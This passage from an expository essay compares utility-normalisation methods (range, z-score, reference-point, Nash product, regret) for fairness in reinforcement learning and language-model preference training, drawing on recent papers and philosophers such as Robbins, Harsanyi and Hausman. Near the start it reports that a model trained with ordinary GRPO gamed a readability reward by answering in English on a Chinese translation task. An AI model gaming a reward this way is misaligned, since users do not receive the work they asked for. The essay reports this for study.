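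| MO-GRPO | 0.66 | 0.69 | 68.8% |

Ordinary GRPO raised readability scores partly by producing English, which the formula scored highly. In translation into Chinese, 69 per cent of the GRPO model's outputs were not in Chinese, compared with 6 per cent for MO-GRPO. Adding a penalty for the wrong language reduced both figures to about 1 per cent, so improving the reward function also solved most of the problem. Ichihara and colleagues also tried normalising with fixed means and standard deviations from an earlier dataset. This worked nearly as well, and they conclude that having a reasonable scale matters more than recomputing it for every group.

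In *GDPO*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) also standardise each reward separately, then rescale the combined advantages across the whole training batch. They compared this with ordinary GRPO on tool use, competition mathematics and programming.

| Task and model | Measure | GRPO | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool use, Qwen2.5-1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| AIME mathematics, DeepSeek-R1-1.5B | Accuracy | 23.1% | 29.4% |
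| | Responses over the length limit | 10.8% | 6.5% |
| Apps programming, DeepSeek-R1-7B | Tests passed | 68.1% | 67.8% |
| | Responses over the length limit | 11.2% | 8.5% |
| | Programs with bugs | 20.3% | 18.8% |

The tool-use figures are averages over five runs. In mathematics, the untrained model was already 29.8 per cent accurate, so GDPO preserved accuracy while shortening the responses. Although length and correctness had equal influence on the updates, the model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while correctness at first fell. In a test with a larger model, halving the weight on length made little difference.

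The rewards in both papers are criteria for a good response, such as correctness and length, although Liu and colleagues describe each reward as capturing a distinct human preference. A designer may decide how much each criterion matters, and the original scales may express that decision. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) avoids standardising the rewards separately because that would erase their relative scale. *CorrGRPO* (2026) keeps the total reward and changes only the number that divides it. *Learn What's Left, Not What's Mastered* (2026) standardises each reward and then adjusts the weights according to how far the model has mastered each objective, which restores information about levels that z-scores remove.

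If we treat the five options as sampled responses and Ana's and Ben's utilities as rewards, MO-GRPO gives c an advantage of 0.38, b 0.11, and a, d and e −0.16 each. MO-GRPO is thus the sum rule with a normalised unit. If a developer used the lower z-score instead of the sum, c would still come first, but only because d and e happen to be the same response. Such duplicates are likely to become more common as training makes a model's responses less varied.

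Standardisation also magnifies weak preferences. If Ben's utilities were 5.010, 5.005, 5.004, 5.000 and 5.000, his z-scores would be the same as before, and small errors in measuring his utilities could decide whether he counted as worst off. Similarly, *RAGEN-2* (2026) proves that the noise in a GRPO update has a lower bound that grows as the variance of the rewards shrinks. *The Dark Room in the Reward Channel* (2026) varied the coefficient of a small extra reward over a tenfold range. Standardisation cancelled the coefficient, and training collapsed in every case.

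Some methods do standardise rewards separately for different people or groups. *From Correctness to Preference* (2026) replaces the average pooled across users with a separate baseline for each user. Wang, Peters and colleagues (2026), in *Personalized Group Relative Policy Optimization for Heterogenous Preference Alignment*, sort users into clusters with similar preferences and standardise each reward using the mean and standard deviation of all earlier rewards for the user's cluster. They tested this method, P-GRPO, on predicting which film a user would watch next, with data from about 6,000 users. Stratified GRPO, in the table below, also standardises by cluster, but only within each batch. Variational preference learning infers users' preferences without fixed clusters.

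| Method | Accuracy | Gap between best and worst cluster |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 71.9% | 12.5 points |
| Stratified GRPO | 73.7% | 11.2 points |
| Variational preference learning | 75.3% | 23.2 points |
| P-GRPO | 75.7% | 11.3 points |

P-GRPO had the highest accuracy, and its gap was about a point smaller than ordinary GRPO's, but its advantages contain no information about which cluster is worse off. In an example from Wang and colleagues, the average reward is 0.8 for a majority cluster and 0.3 for a minority, and standardisation turns both averages into 0. They reason that some preferences are harder to satisfy, so a moderate reward may be a good result for users who hold them. But if 0.3 means that the model serves the minority badly, maximin on the raw rewards would prioritise that cluster, while the z-scores would treat an average response as equally good for both.

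## Reference-point normalisation

Range and variance normalisation take each person's zero from the list of options, so a change to the list can change who counts as worst off. Reference-point normalisation instead picks one named outcome z and gives it the value 0 for everybody. A second named outcome g, which everybody prefers to z, can fix the unit:

vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(z)) / (uᵢ(g) − uᵢ(z)).

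Without g, another convention must set the unit. For leximin, the normalisation assumes that everyone is equally well off in z, and the plausibility of this assumption depends on the choice of z.

| Outcome set to zero | Possible source of the unit | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| The status quo | Range normalisation | Some people may already be worse off than others |
| What happens if negotiations fail | Range normalisation | It rewards people who can make threats |
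| An equal split | Average value of what is divided | Many decisions have nothing to divide |
| Life at a poverty line | Value of a little extra income there | It requires a common measure of income |
| Death | Full health | Most decisions barely affect health |
| A random policy | Each person's best policy | It depends on how we count options |
| A language model before preference training | The reward model | The model may already serve some groups badly |

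Health economists set death at 0 and full health at 1 when they calculate quality-adjusted life years. If Ana would accept at most a 20 per cent risk of death from a treatment that would otherwise cure her, her level with the illness is 0.8. If Ben would accept at most 40 per cent, his is 0.6. Ben counts as worse off than Ana only if full health is equally good for both of them and death is equally bad.

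### Five references for Ana and Ben

We can isolate the effect of the zero by keeping the five-option example in range units, where Ana has utilities 0, 0.6, 0.8, 1 and 1 and Ben has 1, 0.5, 0.4, 0 and 0. If the reference gives Ana p and Ben q, measuring both people's utilities from it makes the relative shift s equal to p − q. The last row uses option f, which Ana finds mediocre and Ben finds terrible.

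| Reference | Ana | Ben | s | Leximin picks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 0 | 1 | −1 | a |
| d | 1 | 0 | 1 | d or e |
| Even chance of a or d | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | b |
| Random draw from the five options | 0.68 | 0.38 | 0.3 | c |
| f | 0.5 | −1 | 1.5 | d or e |

If a is the status quo, every alternative makes Ben worse off, so somebody's gain is negative in every option except a. If d is the status quo, every alternative except e makes Ana worse off. Both cases illustrate the earlier result about free zeros: leximin applied to gains from an efficient status quo never selects a change that anybody would oppose.

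The reference f is inefficient, because Ana and Ben both prefer b, c, d and e to it. As long as f is available, leximin never leaves anybody worse off than at f, since f itself gives both people a gain of 0. Ben gains at least 1 from each of the four improvements and Ana gains at most 0.5, so leximin treats Ana as worse off and picks her favourites among them, d or e. These are Ben's worst options apart from f. If Ana can bring about f by refusing to cooperate, she has a reason to threaten it.

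### Gains are not levels

Suppose we knew that Mira is at level 2 and Tom at level 8 on a common scale. One plan raises Mira to 4 and leaves Tom at 8. Another raises each by 1, to 3 and 9. Leximin applied to levels picks the first plan because its lowest level is 4 rather than 3. Leximin applied to gains picks the second because Tom gains nothing under the first, so he counts as the worst off even though his level is twice Mira's.

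Measuring gains makes sense when people are sharing the benefits of an agreement that each could refuse. It is a poor way to give priority to people who are badly off, because it ignores how well off they were to begin with.

Whether Ana is above or below the reference depends only on her own preferences, so it is meaningful without any comparison between people. A right of veto uses exactly this information. In *Vetoes and missed agreements in language-model bargaining*, Ali (2026) had a language model play three representatives, each told to get the best payoff for its own group. If a vote failed, every group received a fallback payoff. With GPT-4.1, majority rule passed 15 of 24 offers, all at one group's expense, while unanimity passed two, both of which benefited every group.

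Vetoes prevented losses but often left everybody at the fallback. In 60 later games with Qwen3-Next-80B, two of the four possible plans benefited every group, yet only six games ended in agreement on one of them. Showing the proposer how many groups gained under each plan raised this to 31. A program that counted the groups that gain would have found such a plan in all 60 games. Choosing between two plans that benefit everyone is harder, because leximin requires comparing the sizes of different groups' gains.

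An equal split can serve as a similar safeguard. Bogomolnaia, Moulin and Sandomirskiy (2019), in *On the fair division of a random object*, call a rule fair if nobody expects to do worse than under an equal split. In their example, an average job takes either of two repairmen 4 units of effort, so under an equal split each expects to spend 2 units per incoming job. Giving every job to whoever can do it with less effort lowers one man's expected effort to 0.25 but raises the other's to 2.75, which is unfair to the second.

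If the manager sees only that a job takes one man 5 units of effort and the other 3, she cannot safely give either of them more than half of it, because even 3 might be high by the second man's standards. Once she also knows each man's average effort, a fair rule can bring the total effort to within 3 per cent of the lowest that any fair rule could achieve. Bogomolnaia and colleagues say that their rules are not well suited to raising the lowest normalised utility.

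### Regret

A person's regret for an option is the utility of their best option minus the utility of that option. Minimising the largest regret is the same as applying maximin after setting each person's zero at their own best option. For Ana and Ben, this leaves s at 0, so the rule picks b, with regrets of 0.4 and 0.5.

Each person's zero is set by their own best option, so it moves when that option changes. If we add an option worth 2 to Ana and 0 to Ben, without rescaling, Ana's regret rises by 1 in each of the old options. She counts as more deprived because a better option has become available to her. Among the old options, leximin now ranks d and e first instead of b.

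*Preference Elicitation for Policy Optimization and Application to Aligning Heart Transplantation* (2026) deals with learning one set of values. A small regret over one set of policies doesn't guarantee a small regret over another, so the paper aims to learn the utilities themselves.

### Equal marginal utility at a poverty line

Fleurbaey and Zuber propose a reference that doesn't depend on anybody's best or worst option. They measure everybody from the same income z and choose units so that a little extra income at z is worth the same to each person:

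vᵢ(x) = (uᵢ(x) − uᵢ(z)) / uᵢ′(z).

Here uᵢ′(z) is person i's marginal utility at z, the rate at which their utility rises with income.

The argument for the unit assumes that moving income from someone above the poverty line to someone below it never makes things worse, provided that neither crosses the line. If Tom is just above the line and Mira just below, her marginal utility must be at least as high as his, and the reverse must hold if they swap places. Their marginal utilities at the line must therefore be equal. Fleurbaey and Zuber prove that if nobody likes risk, a planner who maximises expected utility and respects unanimous preferences satisfies this transfer condition only by adding up utilities in these units.

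The sum rule needs no zero while the population stays the same. Fleurbaey and Zuber obtain one from a second theorem, which compares different populations. It assumes that, for some income, adding a person with that income to a group who all have it makes things neither better nor worse. It also assumes that a group facing a shared risk is no worse off if one member is replaced by somebody less averse to risk. Together with respect for unanimous preferences, these conditions equalise both utility and marginal utility across people at that income.

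In the range normalisation example, two people divided 100 units of income. One person's utility is proportional to income and the other's to its square root. With z at 25, their normalised utilities at income x are x − 25 and 10√x − 50.

| Income | Proportional utility | Square-root utility |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | −25 | −50 |
| 16 | −9 | −10 |
| 25 | 0 | 0 |
| 36 | 11 | 10 |
| 100 | 75 | 50 |

The more risk-averse person is now worse off than the other at the same income, except at 25. Leximin gives that person about 53 units of income and the other about 47, compared with 38 and 62 under range normalisation. The sum rule still divides the income 25 to 75, because with the line at 25 only the zero of utility has changed and the ratio between the two people's utility units is the same as under range normalisation.

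The philosopher Matthew Adler's alternative assigns utility 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the poverty line. Fleurbaey and Zuber object that the sum rule could then give less priority to a very risk-averse person just below the line than to a less risk-averse person just above it. In one example, extra income at the line would count half as much for the very risk-averse person as for the less risk-averse person.

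Fleurbaey and Zuber designed their normalisation for sums, but they note that rules giving extra priority to the worse off can use it too. Leximin could also use it, but setting everyone's zero at the poverty line means assuming that people with that income are equally well off, even if one of them has a chronic illness. Fleurbaey and Zuber allow "income" to stand for a broader measure of well-being, but that measure must then already be comparable between people. Ana's and Ben's options don't include incomes, so there is no poverty line to measure from.

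### The random dictator

In *Best utility normalisation method to date?*, Stuart Armstrong starts from a method that measures each utility function relative to the result of a random policy. He objects that "random policy" could mean random outputs or a random choice among outcomes, that its average changes if somebody adds a copy of an option, and that it includes actions nobody would consider sensible.

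He therefore proposes a random dictator, which picks one of the utility functions at random and follows the policy that maximises it. Each function's unit is the distance from its expected value under this lottery to its best value. For leximin, we can also use the lottery as the zero. For Ana and Ben, the lottery is an even chance of d or a, which gives each of them 0.5. Option b then has a value of 0.2 for Ana and 0 for Ben, and leximin picks it. Adding f doesn't change this choice, because f is nobody's favourite, whereas under range normalisation it changed the choice to c.

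Armstrong identifies a problem of double counting, which is severe under leximin. Suppose nine people prefer x to y by 1 and a tenth person prefers y to x by 1. The random dictator picks x with 90 per cent probability.

| | Distance from lottery to best option | Level in x | Level in y |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each of the nine | 0.1 | 1 | −9 |
| The tenth person | 0.9 | −0.11 | 1 |

Leximin picks x, because −0.11 is higher than −9. The tenth person seems to lose almost nothing under x, since x was already the likely result. With one person on each side, the levels would be 1 and −1 in both options, and leximin would rank them equally. The size of the majority therefore affects how badly off the minority appears to be.

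One reader of the post adds that if people can choose which policy to submit to the lottery, they might submit one that harms others to worsen the others' position in the normalisation.

### The Nash product

John Nash's 1950 solution to bargaining problems avoids choosing a common unit. It picks the outcome that maximises the product of everybody's gains over their fallback levels dᵢ:

(u₁(x) − d₁) · … · (uₙ(x) − dₙ).

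*S2T-RLHF* (2026) lists the axioms that characterise it: symmetry between the parties, Pareto efficiency, independence of irrelevant alternatives and invariance to each party's scale.

The Nash product's ranking depends on proportional changes in people's gains. If the fallback gives Ana and Ben 0 in range units, c beats b, because from b to c Ana's gain rises by a third and Ben's falls by only a fifth. If Ben's fallback were 0.2, his gain would fall by a third, from 0.3 to 0.2, and b would win with a product of 0.18 to c's 0.16. Using the Nash product therefore requires a zero for each person, but not a common unit.

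*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) compares it with two other bargaining solutions, using the same proportional and square-root utilities as the income example. If the two people don't agree, neither gets anything. The table shows the share of the person with proportional utility, before and after we double the other person's utilities.

| Solution | Original scales | Other person's utilities doubled |
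|---|---|---|
| Nash product | 67% | 67% |
| Kalai–Smorodinsky | 62% | 62% |
| Largest smallest gain | 62% | 83% |

The last row applies maximin to gains. It changes because maximin compares the two people's gains directly, and after the doubling the second person needs less income to reach the same numerical gain.

### Mandal and Gan's four axioms

Mandal and Gan (2023), in *Socially Fair Reinforcement Learning*, argue that the Nash product is the right objective when a learning agent serves several people. Each person has a reward function with values between 0 and 1, and a person's value under a policy is their expected total reward. A fairness measure gives every policy a number, and Mandal and Gan require it to satisfy four axioms:

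- Pareto optimality: a policy scores higher if it is better for somebody and worse for nobody.
- The ratio axiom: the ranking of two policies depends only on the ratio between each person's values under them.
- Anonymity: swapping people's reward functions doesn't change the score.
- Continuity: if one policy scores between two others, some mixture of those two has the same score.

They prove that, with at least four actions available in every state, any measure that satisfies all four axioms ranks policies by the product of people's values. The proof adapts a 1979 result by Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura. Leximin isn't a candidate, because no numerical function represents it. Maximin fails Pareto optimality and the ratio axiom. An OWA with positive, strictly falling weights fails only the ratio axiom. The product satisfies Pareto optimality only when everybody's value is positive, since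 one person's 0 makes the whole product 0.

Mandal and Gan show the failures with two actions and two people. The first person gets a reward of 1 from the first action and 0 from the second, while the second person gets 0.25 and 0.75. Policy 1 chooses each action half the time, and policy 2 chooses the first action three quarters of the time. The table shows each person's average rewards and which policy each rule prefers. The last row adds a case in which the second person's rewards are 0.05 and 0.55.

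| Second person's rewards | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Maximin | OWA, 0.7 and 0.3 | Nash product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.75, 0.375 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Multiplied by 4 | 0.5, 2 | 0.75, 1.5 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Reduced by 0.2 | 0.5, 0.3 | 0.75, 0.175 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

Multiplying by 4 leaves each person's ratio unchanged, so the axiom requires the same verdict in the first two rows, and only the product satisfies this. Mandal and Gan's separate example for weights of 2/3 and 1/3 fails because the OWA ranks policy 2 higher both before and after the change. Their conclusion still holds, because if the second person's rewards are 0.1 and 0.9, dividing them by 10 switches the OWA from policy 1 to policy 2.

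The ratio axiom begs the question against anyone who thinks the rewards are comparable. It implies invariance when each person's numbers are multiplied by a separate constant, so every rule that sorts people by level violates it. If the rewards measure years of healthy life, multiplying the second person's rewards by 4 describes a real improvement. Under policy 1, the first person then has 0.5 years and the second has 2, so it is reasonable to start favouring the first.

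Mandal and Gan use vaccine distribution to introduce their problem: vulnerable people are in immediate need and should have priority. Finding out who is in greater need requires a comparison that the axiom excludes.

The axiom is more reasonable when each person's unit is arbitrary, as with learned utilities. But learned utilities also have an arbitrary zero, and the last row of the table shows that the product depends on it. Mandal and Gan use a reward of 0 as everyone's zero. Before applying their rule to learned rewards, a developer would have to choose a fallback for each person and justify it.

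They also prove that maximising the product gives each of n people at least 1/n of what they would get under the maximin policy. With a fallback of 0 for both Ana and Ben, the maximin lottery gives each of them about 0.57, so each is guaranteed at least half of that. The lottery with the highest product exceeds this guarantee, giving Ana 0.67 and Ben 0.5.

### Base policies and group optima

For a language model, an obvious reference is the same model before preference training. Max–min RLHF already penalises moving away from this model, but in the version that *Projection Optimization* (2025) analyses, the penalty is the same for every group, so it doesn't set anybody's zero. To do that, a developer would subtract each group's average reward under the original model π₀ and maximise

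min over groups g of ( E[r_g under π] − E[r_g under π₀] ).

Setting each group's average reward under the original model to 0 would remove the arbitrary constants that could decide the worst-off group in MaxMin-RLHF. But a group that the original model serves badly would then start at 0 like every other group. The original averages can't identify such a group either, because they depend on those constants. *Controlling Sharpening in LLM Post-Training* (2026) makes a similar point about prompts. It treats a low average reward under the original model as a sign that a prompt is difficult, but says that this is consistent only if rewards have common anchors, as when they give the share of software tests passed.

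*Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) compares summing raw rewards for two objectives with summing transformed rewards, and measures improvement over the model before preference training. The transformed sum is meant to favour responses that are good on both objectives. It produced more balanced rewards than the raw sum, and did much better once training had moved the model far from its starting point.

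Some training methods treat objectives as parties to a bargain, using a reference point that either moves during training or stays fixed. *Expert Merging in Sparse Mixture of Experts with Nash Bargaining* (2025) describes a method for training one model on several tasks, in which the fallback at each step is to leave the parameters unchanged. The reference therefore moves with the model, and a task that fell behind in earlier steps gets no compensation later. *Nash-Bargaining HalpernSGD via Limited-Memory MultiLRSGA* (2026) describes a method that first brings the competing objectives to an equilibrium, then uses it as the fixed reference for measuring all later improvements.

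Other methods measure from the best achievable result. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) considers a range of plausible reward models and minimises the worst regret, measured against the best policy under the same reward model. Adding a constant to a reward model does not change its regret. Measuring each group's regret in this way would therefore remove the dependence on the embedding's origin in the earlier two-feature example, where the largest regret is 2 for both responses before and after the shift. The comparison would still depend on the reward models' units.

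*Groupwise Distortion Guarantees for Preference-Based Alignment* uses a ratio instead of a difference. It calculates distortion, the ratio that Gölz and colleagues used, separately for each group, by comparing the group's average utility with what its own best single mixture of responses would give it. The proposed method, GLHF, takes into account which groups a user belongs to and can give different users different mixtures, whereas the main alternative, Nash learning from human feedback, finds one mixture for everybody.

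One test used ratings of four coffees by 3,369 people. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 played sixteen personas and rated six answers to "Why is the sky blue?" The learners saw one simulated comparison per person. The table gives the average distortion of the worst-off group.

| Method | Coffee | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| GLHF with groups | 1.08 | 1.07 |
| GLHF without groups | 1.25 | 1.35 |
| Nash learning | 1.28 | 1.36 |
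| Every option equally likely | 1.12 | 1.74 |

In the coffee test, the two methods that gave everyone the same mixture achieved higher average utility than the untrained, uniform mixture but lowered utility for several groups. Their worst-off group therefore had a higher distortion than with no training. The uniform mixture did badly on the answers partly because two of the six were factually wrong.

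Distortion removes differences in unit between groups' utilities, but it depends on where each group's zero is set. A group that gets 0.4 when it could get 0.5 has a distortion of 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. Adding 0.3 to all its utilities lowers the distortion to 0.8/0.7 ≈ 1.14 without changing its preferences. GLHF's advantage also comes from serving people differently, which a controller cannot do when Mira and Tom share one thermostat.

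## Can an AI system ground comparisons between people?

Every recipe so far sets each person's zero by convention. A developer who wants to apply leximin or an OWA to Ana and Ben needs some ground for thinking that the convention correctly identifies who is worse off. "Ground" can mean three things here.

- Discovery: there is a fact about whether Ana or Ben is worse off, and the system finds it.
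- Imitation: people already judge who is worse off, and the system reproduces their judgements.
- Fair treatment: the system follows a rule for assigning levels because the rule treats Ana and Ben fairly, whether or not it matches any fact.

Showing that an AI system has discovered how people's welfare compares requires evidence about welfare. Showing that it imitates human comparisons requires agreement with human judges, and showing that it treats people fairly requires a moral argument. Many defenders of range normalisation claim only that it treats people fairly. List (2002) argues in *Are Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility Indeterminate?* that economists have often confused questions of this kind. They observe that no evidence settles who is worse off and conclude that comparisons are impossible, although there may still be good reasons to adopt a particular comparison.

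### The sceptical argument

The case against discovering levels from choices has two premises and a conclusion:

1. Any record of people's choices fits many assignments of levels equally well.
2. What a learning system concludes depends only on its data and its assumptions, including the form of its network, its starting values and its training method.
3. So if a system trained on choices places Ana below Ben, its assumptions put her there.

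In MaxMin-RLHF, the constants that can determine which group has the lowest reward come from the network, not from the choices. Collecting more choices wouldn't determine these constants, because the choices would fit other constants equally well.

The economist Lionel Robbins gave the best-known statement of the doubt in 1932, though he started from introspection. Ana and Ben cannot look into each other's minds to measure satisfaction, so Robbins concluded that there is "no way of comparing the satisfactions of two different people". William Stanley Jevons had already explained why behaviour doesn't help. One mind might be a thousand times more susceptible to feeling than another, but if the ratio were the same for every feeling, nobody could detect the difference, because each person weighs motives only against other motives in the same mind. Jevons's example concerns the unit of each person's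 utility scale, but the same problem arises for the zero point.

Robbins did not want people to stop making comparisons. In his 1938 comment *Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*, he called the practical implications of his disagreement with the economist Roy Harrod "very slender". As Murray Rothbard reports in *Toward a Reconstruction of Utility and Welfare Economics*, Robbins allowed people to proceed on the ethical assumption that everybody has an equal capacity for satisfaction. Rothbard objects that "equal" means nothing without a unit. This is a good objection to anyone who presents equal capacity as an empirical finding. But a rule can create a unit by stipulating what counts as equal, as range normalisation does, and the rule then needs a moral defence.

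Hausman (1995), in *The Impossibility of Interpersonal Utility Comparisons*, reaches a related conclusion without relying on hidden experiences. He criticises the view that people are well off to the extent that their preferences are satisfied. On this view, Ana is better off than Ben if she is higher in her ranking than he is in his. But an ordering contains no distances, so it is unclear what "higher" means. Counting the options below each person's position doesn't help, because we can divide options as finely as we like, and there are infinitely many once we include lotteries. Hausman concludes that ordinal rankings have at most three comparable places: the top, the bottom and everything in between.

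Hausman argues that the only correct method for cardinal utilities with an upper and a lower bound is range normalisation, applied to everything a person has conceived of and not just to the available options. Two people at the very bottom of their rankings have no satisfied preferences, so neither can be at a lower level than the other. This argument doesn't depend on fairness, and if it worked, it would give leximin the comparable levels it needs. But Hausman regards the result as a problem for the preference view, because a talent for imagining bliss would make a person count as worse off, and people at the same place in their rankings often don't seem equally well off.

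Weintraub (1996), in a reply to Hausman, argues that he fails to show that range normalisation is the only method. She adds that his requirement that a theory of well-being yield ethically acceptable comparisons also threatens other plausible theories. Range normalisation would also be hard for an AI system to apply, because a person's choices among available options don't reveal the best and worst things they can conceive of.

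### What the argument leaves open

The premise about choices is hard to deny, given how reward models work, but critics can deny that choices are the only evidence. Greaves and Lederman (2016), in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons of Well-being*, take it as given that some comparisons are true, for example that each of them has a better life than the average slave in ancient Rome had. Anyone who agrees has a reason to look for evidence beyond choices.

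All learning relies on assumptions, so the premise about learning is close to a truism and doesn't show that comparisons are arbitrary. List compares the problem with translation. The philosopher W. V. Quine argued that several conflicting translations could fit everything a language's speakers say and do. People still translate, using convention and simplicity to choose between the candidates.

List therefore distinguishes underdetermined comparisons, where the evidence fits more than one answer, from indeterminate ones, where there is also no fact that makes one answer correct. The sceptical argument shows only that choices leave levels underdetermined. Whether a comparison is acceptable then depends on the assumption behind it. The starting value of a constant in a neural network is a bad basis for saying who is worse off, but other assumptions may be better.

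The table, based on List's analysis, shows which assumptions would be enough if the evidence were complete.

| Evidence | Added assumption | What we can compare |
|---|---|---|
| Choices, with or without lotteries | None | Nothing |
| Choices and a measured reaction to each option | The same reaction means the same level for everybody | Levels |
| Choices among lotteries and a measured reaction to each change | The same reaction means the same gain for everybody | Units |
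| Choices | One named state has level zero for everybody | Who is above or below zero |
| Choices among lotteries | A step between two named states is worth the same to everybody | Units |
| Choices among lotteries | Each of two named states is equally good for everybody | Levels and units |

The last row is reference-point normalisation with two named outcomes. List suggests a bundle of goods that leaves people deprived and one that leaves them with all they could want. His normative judgement is that each bundle has the same value for everyone. If we know only people's orderings, this judgement fixes the top and the bottom but leaves every level in between open, as Hausman found.

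### Similar people in similar circumstances

The reactions in the table might be facial expressions, spoken descriptions, heart rates or brain activity. Suppose an instrument gives Ana a reading of 6 in option b and Ben a reading of 5. To infer that Ana is better off, we must assume that a given reading means the same level of utility for both. A sceptic can claim that all of Ana's utilities are ten times higher and that she shows only a tenth of what she feels, and the readings will still fit.

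John Harsanyi replied in 1955, on scientific grounds, that if two people behave alike in every relevant respect that we can observe, a hidden difference between them is "a completely gratuitous hypothesis". He concluded that we should assume people with similar preferences and expressions get the same utility from similar situations. List notes that one can accept this as a truth about people or merely as good scientific practice. The philosopher Donald Davidson wrote that a sceptic sees no scientific reason to postulate anything at all.

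Harsanyi's reply is a good answer to Jevons's undetectable thousandfold difference, but an AI system has to make comparisons that the reply doesn't cover. It lets us compare Ana with somebody who resembles her in preferences, circumstances and reactions. Ben's preferences are nearly the reverse of hers. To compare the two, we have to know how welfare varies with the traits in which they differ, and we can't infer that from similarity.

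A program will produce comparisons between people even without a sound basis for them. Predicting a tenant's comfort from that of tenants with similar ages, flats and heating bills relies on the assumption that these traits are the ones that matter. If a tenant has chronic pain that isn't in the data, the prediction will be too high, and leximin may give priority to someone else. Inference from similarity can support comparisons of levels if the evidence is about how people react to outcomes, and comparisons of units if it is about how they react to changes.

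Whether such an inference could discover anything also depends on what welfare is. Greaves and Lederman point out that someone who identifies well-being with pleasure can compare people by the similarity of their brain states, while someone who identifies it with a list of objective goods can compare people's circumstances. Comparison is hardest on the preference view, because it starts with a separate ranking for each person. Ng (1997) accepts that economists should prefer objective concepts such as choice when these are sufficient, but argues that they should use subjective concepts and interpersonal comparisons when necessary.

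### Preferences about being somebody else

A defender of the preference view can try to derive comparisons between people from a richer kind of preference. In Greaves and Lederman's example, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Makena may also have what philosophers call an extended preference, between being Makena, with her tastes, and eating meat, and being Laurence, with his tastes, and eating fish. One person's extended preferences form an extended ordering, which compares levels between people. If these preferences also cover lotteries over such positions, they provide a common unit, so in principle they could support leximin, OWAs and the sum rule.

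It isn't obvious that such preferences make sense, because Makena cannot be Laurence. Matthew Adler raised this difficulty but also defends a revised account in *Extended preferences and interpersonal comparisons* (2014). Greaves and Lederman think the difficulty is less serious than it looks, since we readily understand the claim that John would prefer being Queen Victoria to being Spartacus. But John can never act on this preference, so records of choices contain no extended preferences, and a developer would have to ask people about them.

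People might also give different answers, although Harsanyi held that everybody ultimately has the same extended preferences. One argument for this is that preferences have causes, such as upbringing and temperament. If we include all these causes in the description of each life, the argument goes, nothing is left that could make two people rank the lives differently.

Broome (1998), in *Extended preferences*, replies that this confuses the causes of a preference with its objects. Suppose Ana and Ben compare a quiet life with an adventurous one, and we fully describe the temperament of the person who lives each life. Ana and Ben can still rank the two lives differently because their own temperaments differ. Broome concludes that information about preferences alone can never support comparisons between people, and takes this as a reason to reject the view that all information about well-being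 comes from preferences.

Greaves and Lederman also reject the claim that everybody's extended preferences are the same, so somebody has to combine different ones into a single ranking. That is a social choice problem in its own right. Even if we could solve it, they argue, the approach would face a trilemma:

- The combined ranking may conflict with people's preferences about their own lives. For example, if most people would rather be Mira at 18 degrees than Mira at 22, the ranking may put 18 first for her although she prefers 22.
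- It may leave a great many comparisons unsettled, as it would if it included only those on which everybody agrees.
- It may avoid both problems only by making the link between preferences and well-being holistic and ungrounded, which they find deeply unattractive.

Hausman's simpler objection is that somebody may prefer to be Jill rather than Ira because Jill is nobler, which doesn't show that Jill is better off. If they prefer to be Jill because they believe she is better off, the belief explains the preference, so the preference is not independent evidence for the belief. The objection seems decisive against using extended preferences to establish who is worse off. It also suggests asking people directly what they believe about their own welfare or other people's.

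### Correcting for how people use scales

Mira's and Tom's ratings are beliefs of this kind, but Tom rates the same level of comfort four points higher than Mira would. Survey researchers look for such differences with anchoring vignettes, which are short descriptions of imaginary people that every respondent rates. Suppose Mira rates a tenant in a cold, damp room at 1 and a tenant in a moderately warm room at 5, while Tom rates them at 5 and 9. Tom's rating is four points higher for both vignettes, which supports subtracting four from his ratings of his own comfort.

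One vignette is enough to correct the zero if we know that both people use the same unit. Two vignettes can correct the unit as well. If Tom had rated them at 6 and 8, each of his points would equal two of Mira's, and his own ratings of 10 and 7 would become 9 and 3. Corrected ratings can therefore let us compare both levels and units. If we trust only the order of the ratings, a larger set of vignettes can still show roughly where one person's grades fall among another's, which may be enough for leximin.

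The method assumes that Mira and Tom picture the same level of comfort when they read a vignette, and that each rates the imaginary tenants by the same standard as themselves. The first assumption is less likely to hold. Tom may give the cold room a 5 because cold bothers him less. His high ratings would then reflect a real difference in comfort, which the correction would remove. The method does not solve Jevons's problem, because the vignettes can't be used to tell whether someone rates generously or minds the cold less.

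Other evidence can narrow the gap. If Tom also gives high ratings to films, restaurants and train journeys, generosity is the more likely explanation. If he wears a thin jacket in winter and sleeps with the window open, he is more likely to be hardy. An AI system could combine many such clues. It would still have to assume that they mean the same thing in different people, but this is much more reasonable than relying on an untrained constant.

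### Asking who is worse off

Judges could also compare people directly, for example by saying whether Ana in b is worse off than Ben in c. They don't need to say by how much, because leximin uses only the order.

Leximin also requires few judgements when two people disagree about two options. We only have to compare each person's position in the option they like less, unless those two positions are equally bad. Suppose Ana likes b less than c, and Ben likes c less than b. If Ben in c is worse off than Ana in b, his position is the lowest of the four, and leximin picks b. If Ana in b is worse off, hers is the lowest, and leximin picks c.

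Two judgements are therefore enough to put b first among all five options: Ben is worse off in c than Ana is in b, and Ana is worse off in a than Ben is in b. The first judgement also rules out d and e, because Ben likes them even less than c.

A program could fit the Bradley–Terry model to many such judgements, with positions in place of responses. Unlike choices, these judgements link one person's positions to another's, so the fit leaves only one unknown constant, shared by Ana and Ben, which doesn't affect the order of their positions. The sizes of the fitted gaps show only how consistently judges tell two positions apart, so an OWA would need the further assumption that this consistency reflects how much the positions differ in welfare.

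Such a program succeeds at imitation if it predicts what the judges say. For it to discover who is worse off, the judges must also be right, and they may know little about the people they compare. They may notice Mira's complaints about the cold more easily than Tom's silent discomfort. Judges may also mean different things by "worse off", such as being in more pain or having more unmet wishes, so a developer has to specify what they should compare. If they still disagree, the system may have to treat the comparison as unsettled.

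### A common unit without a common zero

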